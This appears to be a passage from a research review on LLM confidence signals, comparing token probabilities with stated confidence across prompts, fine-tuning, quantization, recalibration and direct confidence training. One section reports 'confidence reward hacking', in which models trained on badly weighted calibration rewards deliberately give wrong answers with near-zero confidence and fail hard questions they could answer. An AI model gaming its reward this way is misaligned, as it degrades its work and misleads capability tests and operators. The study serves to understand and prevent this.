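The results may also conflict because the two signals estimate different things. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. If stated confidence mainly tracks commitment, how well it tracks accuracy depends on how often the model commits to wrong answers, which can easily change from one task to the next.

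### One answer, scored after different text

Any two of these studies differ in many ways at once, but Kim and Kang changed one thing at a time. In the experiment described earlier, they scored the same answers after the bare question and after the original prompt, which came from Tian and colleagues and asks for a guess and a probability. They kept the stated probability and the label (right or wrong) fixed for every question. The five models and four datasets make 20 combinations.

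With the bare question, the gap between the two signals averaged 0.304 in ECE, ignoring its direction, and switching to the original prompt moved it by 0.287. In AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and moved by 0.189. Changing the prompt therefore shifted the gaps by about as much as the gaps themselves. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702 because nothing about it had changed. A study would report that stated confidence ranks answers better if it used the bare question, and that the token score does if it used the original prompt.

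These are averages. The better signal flipped in 8 of the 20 combinations under each metric, counting only cases where the statistical intervals supported the result both before and after the change.

The calibration result depends on how hard the questions are, so a benchmark's difficulty can decide which signal looks better calibrated. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, its ECE is at least 0.65 after the bare question and at least 0.07 after the original prompt. If it gets 30% right, the minimums are 0.15 and 0.43, and the bare question looks better. The results fit this pattern. The token score was better calibrated after the original prompt in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none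 of those with accuracy below 50%.

A general rise in scores doesn't change AUROC, so the change in ranking needs another explanation. Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one by one. When they replaced the plain question with an instruction to give only a short guess, the token score's AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.722. Adding the request for a probability barely changed it. The short-guess instruction probably helps because chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence. A short answer such as "Canada" then competes with openings such as "The" or "It", so its probability depends partly on the model's style. When the prompt rules out sentences, the answer competes mainly with other answers. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

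The score rises further because the models in this experiment always wrote the most likely next token, so an answer tends to score high after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang compared each answer with one that the same model gave under the shorter instruction. The two answers scored almost the same when placed after the bare question, but the answer that came from the original prompt scored 0.187 higher on average when placed after that prompt.

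We should not read too much into the flips. The bare question is an unfavourable starting point for the token score. When the comparison starts from the instruction to give a short guess, changing to the original prompt produces a shift of only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, with no flip that the intervals support. When the models answered with a letter from a list of options, the better signal under AUROC never flipped. So this effect can't explain why the medical study and the MMLU-Pro study disagree, since both used multiple-choice questions and took probabilities from the reply as the model wrote it.

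It matters most for short free-text answers, where it doesn't seem to be limited to small models. The five main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion. Closed models, long answers and reasoning before the answer remain untested.

Published comparisons differ in whether they take the probability from a prompt that asks for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve comparisons, which used fifteen methods. Nine methods used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and six used one that did. For four methods, Kim and Kang had to infer this from the method because the papers didn't fully state it. The twelve comparisons aren't a representative sample, and one person did the rating.

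### What happens when the wording or the answer changes

A confidence score should change when the meaning of the answer changes, but not when only the wording does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tests ten ways of estimating confidence for both properties, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. "Robustness" measures how little the score varies when the prompt is reworded and the model gives an equivalent answer. "Stability" measures how little it varies between equivalent answers to the same prompt. Both equal 1 at best. "Sensitivity" measures how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

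| Dataset and signal | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, token | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| SciQ, stated | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| PopQA, token | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| PopQA, stated | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

Stated confidence hardly changes when the prompt or the answer is reworded, but it also hardly changes when the model gives a different answer. The token score changes slightly more with wording and far more with the answer.

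Xia and colleagues show with a simulation that the usual metrics can miss this. Their estimator bases its score on each question's true difficulty and ignores the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of zero. Such a score would still help the insurance operator decide which claims to send to a person, because hard claims go wrong more often. It would be useless for a system that drafts five decisions on one claim and keeps the most confident, since all five would get the same score.

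One weakness of sensitivity is that it counts changes in either direction. In the same simulation, an estimator that output 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as the real token score. But the random estimator's stability was only 0.72, so the token score's high stability and its AUROC, rather than its sensitivity, suggest that its changes carry information.

Differences in the prompts probably explain why Xia and colleagues found a robustness of 0.94 while Kim and Kang found large shifts. Xia and colleagues varied phrases such as "answer the question", but every version also told the model to give only the answer, so none resembled the bare question. Operators can probably reword a prompt without much effect on the token score, but adding or removing an instruction about the form of the answer is likely to have a large effect.

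Stated confidence is also not always stable across equivalent answers. In this test, the model wrote the equivalent answers itself, usually in its preferred form. Stated confidence changed much more when Kim and Kang supplied a less common name for the same thing.

### What to hold fixed before comparing

An operator can't learn from published results which signal will work better on a particular task, so it has to compare them on its own labelled cases. Kim and Kang give a checklist of what to report in such a comparison, and their measurements show which items matter most. Each figure below is the average amount by which one choice changed the gap between the signals.

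| Choice that changed | ECE gap: bare question | ECE gap: original prompt | AUROC gap: bare question | AUROC gap: original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for counting an answer as correct | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Way of combining token probabilities | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| Formula for calibration error | up to 0.027 | up to 0.010 | – | – |

All of these shifts are smaller than the one from changing the text before the answer, which was 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. When the token score comes from the original prompt, the rule for correctness hardly affects the comparison, because both scores were too high and stricter marking made both look worse by about the same amount.

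The most important step is to take the token score from the exact prompt that runs in production, including the chat template (the fixed text that software wraps around each message). Both scores must also describe the same answer, because a model can answer differently when the prompt also asks for its confidence. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the answers from the two prompts differed, at least in wording, on 60% of the questions. Comparing scores across the two prompts would therefore mix the quality of the scores with the quality of the answers.

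Some benchmarks compute the token score of the correct reference answer, whatever the model wrote. This usually makes the token score look better at ranking, but operators can't use the result because nobody has the correct answer when a claim comes in.

Recalibration doesn't fix a score taken from the wrong place. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to the token scores from one prompt and applied it to the scores of the same answers from the other. The average squared error rose from about 0.20 to 0.32 in one direction and from 0.17 to 0.32 in the other. An operator who adds a sentence about answer format to the prompt should therefore recheck the threshold.

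The same applies when one model checks another's work. Kim and Kang gave models finished answers and asked them to state their confidence in each. Confidence was only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong answers written by another model. In 46% of the pairs, both answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got a higher one. Confidence was also 0.044 higher for a model's own wrong answers than for another model's wrong answers to the same questions. A threshold fitted to a model's own answers isn't valid for answers from elsewhere, so a checker needs labelled cases from the source it will check.

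The last requirement is enough labelled cases to tell whether a difference between the signals is real. A paired bootstrap tests this by drawing cases at random with replacement, keeping both scores of each case together, and recomputing the gap thousands of times. If the middle 95% of the results includes zero, the sample doesn't show which signal is better. With 734 to 1,155 questions in each combination, Kim and Kang saw 13 apparent flips in AUROC and could confirm only 8. An operator with 200 labelled claims will often be unable to tell which signal is better, and can then reasonably choose based on cost or access.

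## What fine-tuning for other goals does to each signal

When an operator compares the two signals on labelled cases, the result applies only to the model version tested, and later training can invalidate it. Providers train models to write replies that people prefer or to get more answers right, and customers fine-tune them for particular tasks. This training changes both signals, although it isn't meant to. Token confidence usually becomes less well calibrated. Stated confidence usually rises, which improves its calibration if it was too low before and worsens it otherwise.

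### What text prediction rewards

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Suppose that in some context the text continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time, and nothing in the context shows which is coming. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its average loss is

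$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.39, because each B then adds a large loss. The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* that minimizing this loss brings the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data. The model's probabilities therefore track how often the text makes a claim, which matches how often the claim is true only if the text is representative. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, uses the same loss and so pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in those replies.

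### What a reward for the reply changes

Reinforcement learning lets the model write a whole reply, scores it, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the example above, suppose A is the right answer 70% of the time and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, so training pushes the model to write A every time. Accuracy rises from 58% at $p = 0.7$ to 70% at $p = 1$, but the token score is now 1.0 for answers that are right 70% of the time.

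Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for whole replies in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. If nothing in the objective rewards variety, putting all the probability on one correct reply earns the maximum reward. A mixture of several correct replies earns just as much, so their claim that every optimum looks like this is too strong. They also point out that the extreme probabilities carry over to similar questions, where the same reply may be wrong, and this matters more in practice.

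Preference training, which learns from people's choices between replies, also removes the pressure towards accurate probabilities. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss depends on how much the model has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Xie and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on either reply's absolute probability. Other methods train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such reward models often favour confident replies, whether or not they are right. Rewarding confident wording probably raises stated confidence too.

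When the reward depends only on correctness, the model has no incentive to state one confidence level over another. A right answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model writes "40%" or "95%" beside it, so the stated confidence can drift as training changes other behavior.

### Base models and their tuned versions

OpenAI's GPT-4 report made the effect on token scores widely known in 2023 by plotting calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained "base" model into an assistant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites it for the finding that calibration gets worse even when accuracy improves. More recent measurements on open-weight models agree about token scores but disagree about stated confidence, and few studies have measured both signals before and after the same training.

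Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a four-option exam. The average token ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models with the same plain prompt, and 0.220 for the tuned models with the chat template, so most of the increase came from the tuning. The plain-prompt comparison separates the effect of tuning from that of the surrounding text, which Kim and Kang found affects token scores less in base models. For stated percentages, the average ECE rose from 0.393 for the base models to 0.608 for the tuned models with the chat template.

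*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three such pairs on three benchmarks. Token ECE rose in all nine combinations, from 0.049 to 0.132 on average. Stated confidence also rose in all nine, but its ECE fell in six. ECE depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and for Llama 3.1 8B the rise in stated confidence narrowed that gap on an easy science test but widened it on MMLU. On the science test, average stated confidence went from 49% to 90% while accuracy stayed at 82.2%, and the ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, stated confidence went from 48% to 92% while accuracy went from 64% to 68%, and the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237.

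The two studies probably disagree about stated confidence because they rated different answers. Proskurina and colleagues asked each model about the answer it had chosen, which was usually right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, and three of the four are always wrong, so higher confidence almost always made the result worse. The first design is closer to what an operator needs, which is a score for the answer the model gave. The second is relevant when a model checks candidate answers from elsewhere.

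Even on their own chosen answers, the tuned models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than the token score in eight of the nine combinations and tied with it in the other. Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence is better calibrated in tuned models therefore doesn't hold for these three models, although their comparison was with a sampling estimate.

### Training on correct answers

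Released models have gone through several kinds of training, so comparing base and tuned versions can't show which kind did the damage. Ma and colleagues isolated one. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on maths problems with a reward for correctness only, and measured both signals before and after. These are averages over five sets of maths questions:

| Signal | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
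|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.776 |
| Token | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

After fine-tuning, ECE improved for both signals, mainly because accuracy rose towards scores that were already too high. The token score became slightly worse at ranking overall, though its AUROC rose on one of the five sets. The stated score's AUROC fell on all five and ended close to chance, so for this model an operator would have to rely on the token score.

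Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Ma and colleagues also report an overconfidence error, which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for the token score and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for the stated one. This error is part of the ECE and can't exceed it, but 0.362 is larger than the token score's ECE of 0.248, so the two can't come from the same calculation. The paper also gives the token score's average AUROC before training as 0.796, but its five results average 0.776, which is the value in the table. The result doesn't extend to everything the researchers tested. On three code benchmarks, correctness-only training raised the AUROC every time, though the table doesn't show for which signal.

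Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven tasks, and measured confidence only with scores based on token probabilities. The ECE was 0.163 before this training, 0.135 after further reinforcement learning for correctness, 0.117 after DPO and 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning. The AUROC values, in the same order, were 0.806, 0.809, 0.785 and 0.879. The small improvements in ECE from reinforcement learning and DPO don't mean that these methods are harmless, because Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning before its release. The supervised result comes partly from teaching confidence directly, since the training data included questions asking whether an answer was correct. Still, on the four tasks with fixed labels, where the score is the probability of the label, supervised fine-tuning cut the average ECE from 0.165 to 0.022, as the theory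 predicts.

### Overconfidence from the algorithm itself

Overconfidence can also come from the training algorithm, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, rewarded models with the logarithm of the probability they stated for the outcome that occurred. One task used invented data in twenty categories, each with its own true rate. The other asked Qwen3-4B for the probability that disabling a gene would strongly affect a trait of a cell, and laboratory experiments supplied the answers.

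Three common algorithms work from the difference between a reply's reward and an estimate of the average reward. GRPO, the one Ma and colleagues used, also divides that difference by the spread of rewards within a group of replies to the same question. On the gene task, GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292, while the other two gave 0.040 or less and GRPO without the division gave 0.036. On the invented data, GRPO pushed its predictions to 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and to 1% for every other category. Accuracy was nearly the same for all algorithms, so an accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

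To see how the division does this, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and a group contains three forecasts. The middle columns give each forecast's reward relative to the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average push, no division | Average push, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.13 | +0.50 | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 0.80 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.023 | +0.08 |
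| 0.90 | +0.12 | −0.60 | −0.021 | +0.70 |

Without the division, training favours the accurate forecast of 0.80. The rewards have a spread of 0.10 when the event happens and 0.45 when it doesn't, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident misses. Dividing by the spread shrinks those penalties more than four times as much as the gains, so training favours 0.90 instead. The bias grows as the forecasts become more extreme, and training ends with forecasts near 0.99.

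An operator can't see which algorithm a provider used, and avoiding the division wouldn't be enough anyway. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models without it. Except for one model that often broke the required reply format, models rewarded only for correctness were still more overconfident in their stated numbers than models whose reward also depended on the number.

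### Customer fine-tunes and compressed models

Customers mostly use supervised fine-tuning, which should keep token probabilities accurate and can do so on narrow tasks with fixed labels. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0056 for an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict people's next "like" in Luxembourgish data, and 0.0087 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's average confidence was 0.78 when it was right and 0.66 when it was wrong, so its confidence is accurate on average but separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately.

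Fine-tuning has a less predictable effect on confidence scores for longer outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models for translation, question answering and maths, and tracked how well twelve confidence scores, based on token probabilities or on agreement between repeated outputs, picked out poor outputs for rejection. Performance got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score and better in 104, and 90 of these changes were statistically significant. Nothing about a score before fine-tuning predicted whether it would improve or worsen, and one extra pass over the training data could lower its performance by as much as 0.29, on a scale where a perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0. Part of the change reflects that some of the models couldn't do the task before fine-tuning. One cause the researchers identify is that confidence also depends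 on how closely an output resembles the training data, whatever its quality.

The study didn't test stated confidence, and no published study seems to measure both signals before and after a customer's fine-tune. Fine-tuning on replies that never state a confidence level could easily change how the model states one, so an operator has to check for this.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, can also change the scores without any training. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters had a token ECE of 0.182 at 16 bits and 0.332 at 4 bits, because its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed up. Larger models may be affected less. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found mostly minor changes in average confidence, with exceptions such as a 10% drop for a 4-bit Mistral-7B on one benchmark. Most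 of this work concerns token scores, but *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) also covers stated confidence, for models that read images, and reports no known earlier measurement of how quantization affects error detection in such models.

### Repairing the scores

Retraining is the most thorough repair. Xie and colleagues recommend following reinforcement learning with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. On a set of school maths problems, training on the model's own correct solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. This repair requires access to the weights or a provider's fine-tuning service.

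Changing the prompt takes much less work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when it appears in a user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.179 on average, and it required neither token probabilities nor labelled cases. But three quarters of the answers in that test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence would have helped. On a model's own answers, where accuracy is higher, the same change could make the model underconfident.

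An operator with labelled cases can recalibrate either signal. For stated confidence, the simplest way is to replace each number with the accuracy observed among the cases that received it. If a model writes "95%" for 800 claims and 680 of them are right, the corrected score is 85%. All 800 claims still have the same score, so no threshold can separate the 120 wrong ones from the rest. Recalibration also can't fix a ranking close to chance, like that of the stated score in Ma and colleagues' trained model.

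For token scores, an operator can use temperature scaling. On a finished score $c$, the fitted constant $T$ divides the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With $T = 2$, this takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. The best-fitting constant for the token scores in the insurance example is about 2.1, rounded here to 2 for simplicity.

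| Claims | Right | Raw score | Scaled, $T = 2$ | Raw score after update | Update scaled with old $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 80% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 35% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.988 | 0.90 |

The ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.12. It doesn't fall further because one constant has to serve all three groups, and no temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, where the last group belongs. Because the order of the claims is unchanged, a threshold of 0.81 now automates the same 800 claims as 0.95 did before. (Scaling the logits of three or more options and then recomputing the probabilities keeps the top option for each question, but it can change the order of two questions.)

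The last two columns show why the constant must be refitted after each update. Suppose the provider releases a version that gives the same answers with logits twice as large. Ma and colleagues' training had about this effect, raising average token confidence on one maths exam from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The old constant now lowers the scores only to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. These are all above the threshold of 0.81, so all 1,000 claims pass, including 200 errors, although the model is as accurate as before. The right constant is now twice as large. A real update would also change some answers, so the operator would need new labels too.

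*On Calibration of Modern Language Models* found that recalibration can recover a useful signal from poor token scores on maths problems, and that the number of labelled cases needed for the fit depends on how hard the task is. Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic, because a classifier they trained on token statistics from a model after reinforcement learning reached an average AUROC of only 0.575. But the plain token score from the same model reached 0.749, so the classifier may be the problem.

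The fit should also use the exact version of the model that will run, including its quantization level. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set its thresholds this way for three models and kept the error rate under its limit at every precision, although 4-bit versions lost 2.8 to 3.7 points of accuracy. Coverage fell for Gemma at 4 bits because more of its answers were too uncertain to pass, so quantization can mean more work for reviewers.

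## What happens when stated confidence is trained directly

The training described so far aimed at better answers or more pleasing replies, and the confidence signals changed as a side effect. A developer can also train the stated confidence directly, and this is fairly easy. It is only a token or two that the model writes next to its answer, so a developer who has questions with known answers can also reward well-calibrated numbers. Training can change the stated number without changing the answer, whereas changing an answer's token score also changes how likely the model is to write that answer. In one experiment described below, training cut the stated number's calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

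Training stated confidence directly also makes it easy to distort. Training moves it towards whatever earns the most reward, which may not be the chance that the answer is right. Some rewards that look sensible even teach a model to give wrong answers.

### Rewards for an accurate number

The loss used in pre-training is a proper scoring rule, which makes the true probability the best forecast, and a developer can reward a stated number with a rule of the same kind. The two most common ones work as follows, where $c$ is the stated confidence:

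| Rule | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ |
| Logarithmic | $\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ |

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The average Brier reward is then

$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is highest at $c = p$. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.70 scores −0.21 on average and 0.95 scores −0.27. Under the logarithmic rule, the same two confidences score −0.61 and −0.93. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer at 0.99 scores −4.6 under it and −0.98 under the Brier rule, and the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1.

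Many natural-looking rewards aren't proper. Suppose a model that states confidence $c$ gets a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $(2p-1)c$, which is highest at $c = 1$ whenever $p$ is above one half. A model trained this way learns to state 100% for answers that are right 51% of the time.

### Why a wrong answer can pay

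A proper scoring rule gives a model the highest expected reward for stating the true probability that a given answer is right, but the model also chooses the answer. If it states that probability, $p$, its average Brier reward is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is either certainly right or certainly wrong. A model that writes gibberish and states 0% confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated and gets the same reward as a model that answers everything correctly with 100% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with either rule alone, its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four of their datasets.

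The obvious remedy is to add a reward for being right, but this works only if the two parts are in the right proportion. Let $k$ be the weight of the Brier part, so that a right answer earns $1 - k(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-kc^2$. A model that tries its best and states its true chance $p$ earns on average

$$p - kp(1-p)$$

With $k = 2$ this is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns about 0, so on hard questions it beats trying. With $k = 1$ the average is $p^2$, which is always positive, so trying always pays. For a question with $p = 0.4$, the rewards are:

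| | $k = 2$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, stating 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Wrong answer, stating 0.40 | −0.32 | −0.16 |
| Average for trying | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Deliberately wrong, stating about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. On these questions, a non-answer with a confidence of 0 scores higher on average than an attempt, so training reinforces it even if the model has no plan to game the score.

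The problem is worse under the logarithmic rule. If a right answer scores $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one scores $\ln(1-c)$, a model that tries its best and reports its confidence honestly has a negative average score for every $p$ below about 0.648. Giving up then scores better, even on questions the model would get right 60% of the time.

A calibration test doesn't reveal the problem, because the low numbers match the low accuracy. Overall accuracy may not reveal it either. Tan and colleagues note that it could even rise during training, as the model improves on easy questions and stops answering hard ones correctly. The damage might be small for the insurance operator with a threshold of 0.95, since a claim with a 40% chance of a right decision goes to a reviewer anyway, though the reviewer would get a useless draft. A test of the model's capabilities would be more misleading, because the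 model would fail every question of this kind although it could answer 40% of them.

### Rewards that can't be hacked this way

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Write $f(c)$ for the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ for the reward for a wrong one. They require that higher confidence never earns less when the answer is right or more when it is wrong, that the pair forms a proper scoring rule, and that the average reward for honest effort never falls as the chance of success rises. They prove that a pair of smooth functions meets all these requirements exactly when

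$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for all } c, \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as $c$ approaches 0. (If the ratio is strictly negative, honesty is the only best policy and not just one of several.)

Every Brier weight $k$ above zero meets the first condition, so only the second limits the choice of $k$. At a stated confidence near 0, a right answer must get at least as much reward as a wrong one. With $k = 2$, a right answer gets −1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so the model is rewarded for being wrong. The condition becomes $1 - k \ge 0$, so the Brier weight can be at most 1. The logarithmic version fails at any weight, because $\ln c$ falls without limit as the stated confidence $c$ approaches 0. A developer can still use it with a small weight and a floor on the stated confidence. At a weight of about 0.19, a floor of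 0.5% is enough.

To see whether models learn the trick in practice, Tan and colleagues used a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with source passages. Their version removes two of the sources at random, so some questions lose one or both of the passages they depend on. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct reached these accuracies:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
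| Correctness and Brier, $k = 2$ | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Correctness and Brier, $k = 1$ | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |

With $k = 2$, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, which is the pattern the theory predicts. Some models trained with hackable rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

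The results on the other datasets were less regular. On BigMath, a set of maths problems, the $k = 2$ reward did almost no harm, even on hard problems, where accuracy was 0.319 compared with 0.323 for the correctness-only reward. On DeepMath-103K, another maths set, the same reward drove accuracy to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work. Until that is known, seeing little harm on one dataset is weak evidence that a hackable reward is safe on another.

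Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either, because they describe the best possible policy, which training may not find. One reward that meets them gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. It punishes overstatement more than understatement. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.90 instead of 0.70 lowers the average reward by 0.13, and stating 0.50 lowers it by 0.05, while the Brier reward falls by 0.04 in both cases. An operator who automates decisions might well prefer a model with this bias, and the trained models did generally lean in the direction their reward favored. But on DeepMath-103K, this reward cut accuracy on easy problems from 0.531 to 0.331, although it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

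All three models in these experiments are small. Besides Qwen 2.5 3B, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on two of the datasets and Gemma 4 E2B on one. Larger models may well learn the trick more reliably.

### Successful training, and how far it carries

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reward with $k = 1$ and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, reflect on its uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number. The paper compared this model with a version trained only for correctness, testing both on HotpotQA with some sources removed and on six datasets not used in training. The token score in the table is the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the classifier is a second model of the same size trained only to judge answers.

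| Reward and signal | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: ECE | Six other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, token | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier part of the reward improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1% with it and 63.0% without it. Most of the calibration gain came from the reward rather than from reflection. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier part reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

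The second row is the most relevant to an operator choosing between the signals. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's token score still ranked answers slightly better than the trained number, and recalibration could have fixed its ECE. On the other datasets, the trained number ranked answers better by 0.08. In a second experiment, on maths problems, the token score had an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.67 for the trained number. Damani and colleagues attribute the token score's poor results to the effect described earlier, in which the model settles on an answer while it reasons.

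Training can also target only the stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) had the model answer first, froze the answer, and applied the logarithmic reward only to its stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. Since the reward can't affect the choice of answer, the model can't gain by giving up on hard questions. With the main model, Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of the stated confidence on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 0.586 to 0.859, compared with 0.780 for the untrained model's token score. This method doesn't improve the answers, so a developer who wants better ones has to train them separately and then retrain the stated confidence, because the old numbers describe the old answers.

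*ConfTuner* needs no reinforcement learning at all. It takes the probabilities $q_i$ that the model gives to each possible number from 0 to 100 and computes the average Brier penalty over them:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586, and training shifts probability towards lower numbers. If it is right, the loss is 0.106. The average loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance that the answer is right. Training took 2,000 labelled examples and four minutes on four graphics processors, which shows that stated confidence can be changed with little data and compute.

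The next table gives the ECE of the stated confidence before and after training with these two methods. The averages over the other four datasets are calculated from the results for each one.

| Training method | Model | Training dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic reward, answer frozen | Llama 3 8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | Medical exam: 0.448 → 0.115; common sense: 0.282 → 0.293 |
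| Brier penalty on number tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | Four datasets: 0.226 → 0.125 |
| Brier penalty on number tokens | Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | Four datasets: 0.380 → 0.210 |
| Brier penalty on number tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | Four datasets: 0.315 → 0.254 |

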